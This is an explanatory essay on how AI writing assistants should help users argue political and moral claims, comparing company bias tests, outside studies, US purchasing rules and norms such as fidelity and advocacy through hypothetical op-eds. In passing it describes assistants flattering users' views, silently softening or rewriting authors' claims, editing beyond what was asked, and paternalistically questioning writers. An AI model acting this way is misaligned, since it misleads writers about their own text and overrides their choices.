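Microsoft's plans could matter a great deal to writers because its assistant is built into Word. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page draft code that focuses on keeping humans in control of very capable AI. Microsoft intends the code to guide the models it develops from 2027, so the draft doesn't show how the assistant in Word treats an argument now.

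### How companies test for even-handedness

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes Anthropic's main test, which used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same task from opposite political sides. One prompt might ask for an essay on why the Democratic approach to healthcare is better, and the other for one on why the Republican approach is. A Claude model then judged whether the two responses were equally detailed, engaged and well argued. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. All of these models now have successors.

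This is a sensible test of whether an assistant helps one side more than the other. It would catch a model that wrote three careful paragraphs for Democrats and one cursory paragraph for Republicans. But it provides little evidence about whether an assistant preserves a writer's argument when editing, because the model starts from a short instruction rather than a writer's draft.

Suppose two people write about assisted dying, and readers place their drafts at 10 and 90 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). One assistant returns versions at 40 and 60, and another returns versions at 2 and 98. Each assistant treats the two sides equally but misrepresents both writers, the first by making their views more moderate and the second by making them more extreme.

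Anthropic's second measure counts how often a response acknowledges opposing arguments. This is good when an assistant answers a question, but an assistant helping with an op-ed could score higher by adding a concession that the author never made, which changes her position in a way she wouldn't want.

OpenAI's test, from *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), has a similar limitation. The company wrote roughly 500 prompts on 100 topics, worded from neutral to strongly liberal or conservative. A model graded the answers for five kinds of bias, including giving personal political opinions, covering only one side, and amplifying the user's slant. GPT-5 scored about 30% better than earlier models. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* argues that what OpenAI calls bias looks more like sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear.

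That habit is a fault when an assistant is answering a question, but an assistant helping with an op-ed is supposed to work within the writer's point of view. A model trained to tone down charged political language might also tone down the writer's draft, unless it was also trained to tell the two situations apart.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a broader set of OpenAI tests, which measures how well models follow the Spec as a whole. The tests date from March, before OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the first of its five values. A natural addition would be a set of real drafts with notes from their writers on which claims an edit must keep.

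### What outside tests measure

Researchers outside the companies have also mostly tested balance. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. People saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models, and Republicans and Democrats often agreed about it. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the perceived slant. The study did not test how an assistant would change a conservative's letter.

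*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a standard called maximum equal approval. As many people as possible on each side should agree that an answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who agree should be the same on each side. An answer about assisted dying that 70% of supporters and 70% of opponents consider fair would meet the equality condition, but one that 90% of supporters and 50% of opponents consider fair would not, even though the average is the same.

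An op-ed will fail this standard, and should, because it isn't trying to include the other side's perspective. But the same idea could apply to the editing of op-eds. Researchers could ask authors on both sides whether the edited version still says what they meant, and check whether the percentage who say yes is high and equal for each side. This would measure faithfulness and balance.

The best measurements of faithfulness come from academic studies described earlier, such as *PeerReveal* and the UK study by Röttger and colleagues. Neither is a test that companies routinely run before releasing a model.

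### United States purchasing rules

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second requires it to be a neutral, nonpartisan tool and bars its developer from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgements into its output.

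The second principle makes an exception for such judgements if they are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". An official who asks for a speech against assisted dying has prompted the judgement, so the order doesn't require the model to add the case in favour. Developers can also disclose their instructions or specifications to show that they comply, which gives them a reason to publish documents like the Model Spec.

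In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to put the principles into contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. These rules cover only what the government buys, but a company may well sell much the same model to a citizen writing to a newspaper.

The word "intentionally" also limits what the order can do about unwanted changes to an author's text. If a side effect of training makes a model replace appeals to tradition with appeals to equality, its developer may not have intended any political judgement.

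### "Tighten my op-ed against assisted dying"

Suppose a man sends an assistant this request with a draft that includes the following passage:

"Parliament should never let doctors help patients to die. Every place that has legalized it has gone on to offer it to people who weren't dying. My father was a burden to us for two years, and I would not give back a day of it."

The second sentence is false. Canada did extend assisted dying to people whose deaths were not reasonably foreseeable, but Oregon has required a terminal illness since its law took effect in 1997.

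The table applies the two companies' rules to the draft. Neither company has published an answer to this exact request, so the entries are inferences from the general rules.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing only his side | Allowed, because he has explicitly asked for a perspective | Allowed, because the op-ed doesn't express Claude's own view |
| "Never" | GPT can question it but shouldn't replace his judgement with its own | Claude can question it but shouldn't quietly weaken it |
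| "Every place" | The guidance on false premises gives GPT a reason to point out the error | Claude should volunteer the correction, since he would want to know |
| The sentence about his father | GPT should adapt to the style he prefers | Claude should respect standards he hasn't stated, such as keeping his voice |

In practice, the two sets of rules lead to similar results. A good response under either would shorten the passage, keep "never", and tell him about Oregon in a separate note. He could then write that Canada later extended assisted dying to people who weren't dying, which is true and still supports his argument. An assistant that changed "every place" to "some places" without telling him would fix the error but leave him unprepared if a reader asked which places he meant.

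The sentence about his father is harder to edit. Supporters of assisted dying often say that patients don't want to be a burden, and he answers them by accepting the word and saying that the burden was worth it. Because "burden" is an unkind word, an assistant might cut it or write that caring for a relative can be rewarding. General rules about intent and voice can help an assistant preserve his point, but only if it notices that he is answering an argument.

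## What should an assistant do when asked to help argue a moral claim?

OpenAI and Anthropic both let their assistants argue one side of a moral question on request, but that leaves open what the assistant should aim for in the draft. It could try to say exactly what the writer thinks, make her side as persuasive as possible, protect her readers from weak claims, make her think first, or keep thousands of writers from making the same case. Each aim has good arguments for it, but no single draft can fully achieve them all.

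Suppose a woman named Ruth asks an assistant for a short newspaper column and gives it these notes:

"Argue that the council should refuse the homeless shelter a charity wants to open on Station Road. My son's classroom looks straight onto the building, and there won't be any staff at night. I do feel bad, because people need somewhere to sleep. I'd probably be OK with it if they paid for night staff."

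The table shows how an assistant might respond under each of five norms.

| Norm | The assistant's aim | What it might send Ruth first |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Say what the writer thinks, as strongly as she thinks it | "People need somewhere to sleep, but I can't support the Station Road shelter unless it has staff at night." |
| Advocacy | Make the best case for the side she has chosen | "A charity wants to open a shelter beside a school and leave it unstaffed all night. The council must refuse." |
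| Honesty to readers | Avoid strengthening claims beyond the evidence | "I don't know whether an unstaffed shelter would put children at risk, but I don't want my son's school to find out." |
| Reflection | Question the writer before drafting | "Would you want the council to approve the shelter if it had night staff?" |
| Pluralism | Avoid pushing many writers towards one view | "From my son's classroom you can see the building where a charity wants to open a shelter." |

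### Say what she thinks, or make her best case?

One argument for fidelity is that other people act on what a signed column says. A councillor who reads the faithful version learns that night staff would win Ruth over, and could ask the charity to pay for them. A councillor who reads the advocate's version will count her as a firm opponent and may not look for a compromise. Abdulhai and colleagues appeal to a similar norm for editing when they compare AI revisions with those of human copyeditors, who make small, targeted changes and preserve the author's voice.

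But Ruth wrote her notes in a hurry, so even a draft that follows them closely could misstate her considered view. "I'd probably be OK with it" could be a firm condition or a polite aside, and the assistant can't tell which without asking her.

Ruth also asked for an argument, not an account of her mixed feelings, and columnists often leave out their doubts. In *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill explained why strong one-sided arguments are valuable. He thought people had no good grounds for an opinion until they had met the opposing case in its "most plausible and persuasive form". If an important truth had no opponents, he wanted people to imagine some and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate could invent. On this view, a forceful column against the shelter would benefit the shelter's supporters.

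Mill also wanted people to hear these arguments from someone who believes them. An assistant might decide that the best argument against the shelter is that permanent flats would help homeless people more. If Ruth has never considered this, a column built on it wouldn't come from someone who believes it. She might come to agree after reading the draft, but then the assistant would have changed her reasons as well as her prose.

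Lawyers argue for other people under rules that balance advocacy with honesty. Under the Nebraska Judicial Branch's *Candor toward the tribunal*, a lawyer must present a client's case "with persuasive force" and doesn't have to be impartial. This is fair because the other side normally presents its own case. When a judge hears only one side, the lawyer must disclose all important facts, including those that hurt the client.

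A newspaper column is between these two situations. Supporters of the shelter can send a reply, but many people will read only Ruth's column. Pure advocacy is therefore easier to defend when an editor prints two opposing columns side by side.

### What does she owe her readers?

Ruth's readers can't see her notes, and some may sign a petition because of what she claims. An assistant that is honest with them wouldn't write, without evidence, that the shelter "will bring crime to the school gates."

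Asking an assistant for the most persuasive text may make its claims less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that 19 models made in conversations about political issues. Prompts and training methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The study examined conversations rather than drafted columns, but a request for "the strongest possible case" could plausibly have a similar effect.

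Honesty can also conflict with fidelity if Ruth is surer than the evidence allows. "Somebody will get hurt" presents her prediction as a fact, while "I'm convinced somebody will get hurt" expresses the same conviction without implying that anyone has shown it to be true. An assistant has less reason to qualify her moral claims. No study could prove that the council ought to put the school first, so adding "arguably" would only make her sound less committed.

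A column can meet this standard and still mislead people. Ruth could describe one shelter that caused trouble and leave out ten that didn't, without writing anything false. Requiring her to mention all eleven would make sense for a council report, but readers expect an opinion column to be selective. The assistant could still tell Ruth about the other ten, since a supporter of the shelter may bring them up.

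### Is it paternalistic to ask questions first?

The main argument for reflection is that people often don't know their own position well. Mill wrote, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." *Critical Inker* (2026), which describes a writing tool built around questions, argues that when assistants supply answers and revisions, they improve the finished text but leave writers fewer chances to reflect.

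Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a strict version of this norm on people writing about the four-day working week. The assistant coached them from the start but wouldn't simply write for them until their draft contained a position and a supporting argument. The AI's wording made up 27% of their final essays, compared with 47% for people who used an ordinary chatbot. The coached writers found that writing took more effort, but their whole session, including a later task of checking AI-written passages, took about as long as the chatbot users' session.

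It's less clear that having to take a position caused the difference. In another group, the assistant was due to unlock at a set time regardless of what the person had written, and the AI's wording made up only 25% of their essays. More than a third of that group submitted without getting the unlocked version, which probably also reduced copying. Coaching and delay may therefore explain much of the benefit.

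The obvious objection is that Ruth asked for a column, and it would be paternalistic to draw her into a discussion of ethics she didn't ask for. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models from written principles, includes a principle against this kind of paternalism. Under that principle, a model should point out risks the person may have missed and "then respect their choice", without lecturing or moralizing.

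An assistant can still ask some questions under that principle. Ruth's answer to "Would night staff change your mind?" would help it write what she means. Asking "Have you thought about where these people will sleep?" would be an attempt to change what she thinks, and she has already said that she feels bad about it. Assistants should ask questions like the one about night staff when the answer would change the draft, and challenge only writers who want it.

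One check for hidden steering is whether the assistant would ask the other side an equally awkward question. If it asks Ruth, who opposes the shelter, about people sleeping outside, it should ask a supporter about the school.

Even fair questions can weaken a claim. Favero and colleagues illustrate their questioning chatbot with an invented student who writes that getting the right answer means having learned something. After three questions, the student writes that a right answer alone doesn't show learning. That's a better claim, but the chatbot chooses its questions by looking for weaknesses, so writers who use it may tend toward more qualified positions. An assistant could also ask, "Have you put this as strongly as you mean it?"

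### Does the assistant have to be neutral?

Pluralism matters because the same assistant may help people in hundreds of towns. Each column about school safety could be reasonable, but together they could crowd out every other reason to oppose a shelter. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a range of AI systems with different leanings could be closer to neutral as a group. For Ruth's column, pluralism mostly means using the view from her son's classroom, a detail few other writers could give.

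An assistant shouldn't promote pluralism by talking a user out of a common argument. If her concern is safety, steering her towards a rarer argument about planning law would make the debate more varied by misrepresenting her. Pluralism works better as a responsibility for developers, who can look for patterns across many conversations.

An assistant may have little need to intervene when people do much of the work themselves. In the experiment by Su and colleagues, people who used any of the three kinds of assistant wrote essays about as varied in content as those by people writing alone. Essays that AI wrote on its own were 64% less varied on the same measure.

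Choosing neutral words won't keep the assistant out of the dispute either. It could call the building a "shelter", a "hostel" or a "facility", and the people in it "the homeless", "rough sleepers" or "our homeless neighbours". Fisher and colleagues point out that a moderate position is still a position, and that staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports that the philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect, and thought neutrality of effect was impossible. Even if an assistant follows the same steps for both sides and its developer intends to favour neither, one side could still benefit more. For example, in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), every model persuaded people more when it argued for a policy (the Democratic position) than when it argued against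 it. The models may have argued better for that side, or the participants may have been more open to persuasion in that direction.

But some choices are more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality can be a matter of degree. If Ruth writes "homeless shelter", the assistant should keep the phrase. It may favour one side slightly, but she chose it and will have to defend it.

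For Ruth's original request, the assistant could therefore write the faithful version and add a note: "I kept your condition about night staff. I can cut it if you'd rather oppose the shelter outright." If she accepts, her readers won't learn about her doubts, but she will have made that decision herself.

### If she has no settled view

Suppose Ruth instead writes, "I want to send the paper something about the shelter, but I don't know what I think." She has stated almost no view for the assistant to be faithful to, and advocacy would require it to pick a side for her.

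She might then adopt that side without noticing how much the assistant had influenced her, a risk that *Reactive Writers* also describes. The assistant may not protect her much by giving reasons. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that people followed the chatbot's moral advice just as readily when it gave no reasons, though they found advice with reasons more plausible. The same was true when the researchers said the advice came from a moral advisor, so the problem isn't unique to AI.

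The assistant can help Ruth most here by encouraging her to reflect. It could give her the best short case for each side and ask which facts would matter to her, such as whether the shelter would have staff or where people sleep now. It shouldn't pretend that every question has two equally good answers, a practice Fisher and colleagues criticise as "both-sidesism". If the charity's published plan includes night staff, the assistant should tell her before she decides.

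A long series of questions can also become a way of seeking approval. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes users who repeatedly asked whether they were doing the right thing and often adopted the assistant's standards. If Ruth asks for a verdict, the assistant can return to what she has said matters to her. If she can't decide, she could also write a good column about why.

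### If she relies on a false statistic

Suppose Ruth's notes say that crime doubled in the next town after a shelter opened there, while police figures show it rose by 4%. Fidelity to her views is a reason to keep the claim, because she believes it. But her readers would rely on it for information about the town, not about her beliefs.

An assistant could sensibly follow the rule for lawyers. A lawyer who knows that a client wants to use false evidence must try to talk the client out of it, and must refuse to offer it if that fails. An assistant could show Ruth the police figure and suggest an argument that doesn't depend on crime having doubled. If she insists on the false figure, the assistant should leave it out of anything it drafts and tell her so.

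The comparison has limits, because an assistant may have poor information about crime in a small town. Lawyers can give clients the benefit of the doubt as long as they don't ignore an obvious falsehood. If the assistant can't check the figure, it should ask where it came from and perhaps name the source in the column. Deleting the figure without telling Ruth would be worse, since she might repeat it at the council meeting.

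### If her draft demeans homeless people

Suppose Ruth sends a draft that says, "These people are vermin, and the charity wants to put them next to our kids." A strictly faithful assistant could turn this into a paragraph about "individuals whose presence is incompatible with a safe environment". The new version would still be contemptuous, but more readers might take it seriously.

A serious objection to fidelity is that an assistant could do more harm than Ruth's original sentence by making her contempt sound reasonable. In the UK study, Röttger and colleagues found that AI help made writers seem better educated, friendlier and less disgusted, and that readers trusted them more.

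Defenders of fidelity can reply that suppressing an opinion doesn't get rid of it, as Mill argued about unpopular views. But Mill accepted that suppression could stop such views from spreading. Someone who wants to protect homeless people from abuse may consider preventing that spread a good enough reason for an assistant not to help.

The assistant can often separate the position from the insult. In the study of constructive comments, an Indian reader explained their opposition to same-sex marriage while accepting that same-sex couples should be free to live together. Ruth could similarly oppose the shelter without calling anyone vermin. The assistant could offer that version and say, "I've left out the comparison with vermin and kept your argument about night staff."

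Removing the contempt won't work if it is the writer's main reason for her claim, because the column would then be about staffing, which she doesn't care about. In that case, the assistant should decline to write the demeaning part and tell her so, without substituting a more acceptable reason.

It is hard to defend an assistant that softens a moral claim without telling the author, even when the softer text is better. Ruth may put her name to a view she doesn't hold, and homeless people who read it may think she is more sympathetic than she is. Human editors often tone down angry drafts too, but good ones let the author see the changes. An assistant can do that in one sentence, even if announcing every change might start an argument.

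Shahid and colleagues see a conflict between protecting vulnerable groups and making room for a wide range of moral views. They suggest that platforms disclose the values behind their rewrites and let users adjust the weight of each value. These changes could help someone whose appeals to tradition keep disappearing from the rewrites, but they wouldn't settle whether the assistant should ever write "vermin". Shahid and colleagues also worry that conservatives who feel misrepresented will move to more extreme platforms, though their experiment didn't test this.

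### If the task is a student's ethics essay

A teacher might ask students to write an essay on whether a town may refuse a homeless shelter. The essay is meant to show how each student reasons, so a polished draft from an assistant would defeat its purpose even if it expressed the student's view perfectly.

Reflection should therefore come before the other norms. Mill warned that people who never discuss a true opinion hold it as "a dead dogma, not a living truth", and a student could get that kind of opinion from an excellent AI essay. Challenging questions are also less paternalistic in an ethics class, because people take one partly to have their views challenged.

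Evidence that questions improve essays is still limited. In a classroom study by Favero and colleagues, about 40% of students improved their scores. Students who moved from discussing an idea to revising it tended to gain more, though this may be because stronger students do it more often. Favero and colleagues also cite a study by Wang in which a questioning assistant improved students' use of evidence and counterarguments more than ordinary feedback did, but not their statement of a position.

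Some students will avoid the questions. Three of the 65 in the classroom study spent most of their messages going off topic, trying to hack the chatbot or asking it to write the essay. An assistant often can't tell whether a request is homework. It can ask, and it should respect a teacher's rules when it knows them, but it shouldn't treat every adult who writes about ethics as a student.

### If she asks only for grammar

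When Ruth sends a finished column and asks for grammar corrections, the assistant should almost always leave her arguments as they are. She has already chosen them, and she didn't ask for new ones, even better ones.

Models tend to edit more than they are asked to. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits to student essays, the models removed 31% to 56% of the pronouns and used 40% to 87% more adjectives. The students' own revisions usually changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. If an assistant changes "I'm scared for my son" to "There are serious safety concerns," readers can no longer tell who is scared.

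The table shows how the norms apply to light editing and to drafting.

| Norm | Light editing | Drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Change no claim, reason or degree of certainty | Follow the notes, and ask about gaps that matter |
| Advocacy | Add no arguments | Strengthen the case as far as the writer wants |
| Honesty to readers | Point out false claims in a separate note | Write no claim known to be false |
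| Reflection | Ask only if a sentence could mean two things | Ask a few questions that would change the draft |
| Pluralism | Keep the writer's own words | Use the writer's reasons before adding common ones |

Honesty requires different things of the assistant in the two columns because it plays a different part in each. If it only corrects a comma in a false sentence Ruth wrote about crime, a warning beside the text is enough and she can decide what to do, but if it drafts the sentence, it has put the false claim into words for her.

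The same reasoning can apply to a demeaning draft. Correcting its spelling adds little to its force, and people who spell well can publish contempt without help. Some people may reasonably think an assistant shouldn't improve such a text at all, and almost everyone would agree that it shouldn't improve a threat.

An assistant can correct punctuation without comment, but it should tell the writer about any change to a claim, a reason or how sure the writer sounds. *Who Owns the Text?* recommends making AI's influence transparent, adjustable and reversible. A note such as "I changed 'must refuse' to 'should reconsider' in the last line" lets the writer judge the change and undo it, while "I improved the clarity" is too vague for that. Readers won't see the note, so the writer still has to decide whether they can honestly publish the edited version under their own name.

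### Who gains a voice?

The best reason to offer this help may be that many people have something to say but can't write it well. The charity that wants to open the shelter may employ someone to write for newspapers, while Ruth has only half an hour to write after her son goes to bed. With this help, someone who sleeps outside the station could answer her column from a phone, perhaps in a second language.

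Readers judge people by their prose. In the UK study, AI multiplied the odds that a writer seemed more educated by 5.3 and the odds that they seemed to be a native English speaker by 4.1. If people who find writing hard use AI, an editor who rejects clumsy letters might print more of theirs. Some of them may also find that the AI version says what they mean better than their own did.

Röttger and colleagues are less optimistic. Access to AI is unequal, so it could add to the advantages some people already have. Readers also learn less about a writer from polished prose once everyone can produce it. Help of this kind only hides the signs that readers use to dismiss people, so it doesn't make readers any fairer to someone who writes without it.

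The argument from access supports helping people express their own views more than it supports making the strongest case for their side. If the man outside the station wants to say that shelters frighten him too, and an assistant gives him the standard case for building one, the newspaper will publish an argument under his name that leaves out what he wanted to say.

Requiring people to reflect first can also keep some of them from getting help. Nine of the 107 people who had to state a position and a reason to unlock the assistant's drafting mode never unlocked it. In that experiment, 97.5% of people had an undergraduate degree, so the rule could exclude a larger share of people who find writing hard, and they may need the help most. Letting them explain their view aloud or in rough notes would be fairer.

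### Which disagreements are about facts?

Researchers could settle some of these disputes by testing whether assistants ask opponents of a shelter harder questions than they ask supporters, whether writers still endorse their revised views a month later, and whether polishing a contemptuous column makes it more persuasive or only easier to read. Editors could compare letters written with and without AI to see who gets published because of it.

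Even if everyone accepted the results, people would still disagree about whether readers have a right to know about Ruth's doubts. They would also disagree about whether a demeaning opinion deserves the same help as any other, and whether a more varied debate is worth making one person's column less persuasive.

The dispute about paternalism involves both facts and values. If most writers turned out to be glad that an assistant questioned them, that would weaken the claim that questions are disrespectful. But Ruth might not be glad, and someone would still have to decide whether helping most writers justifies slowing her down.
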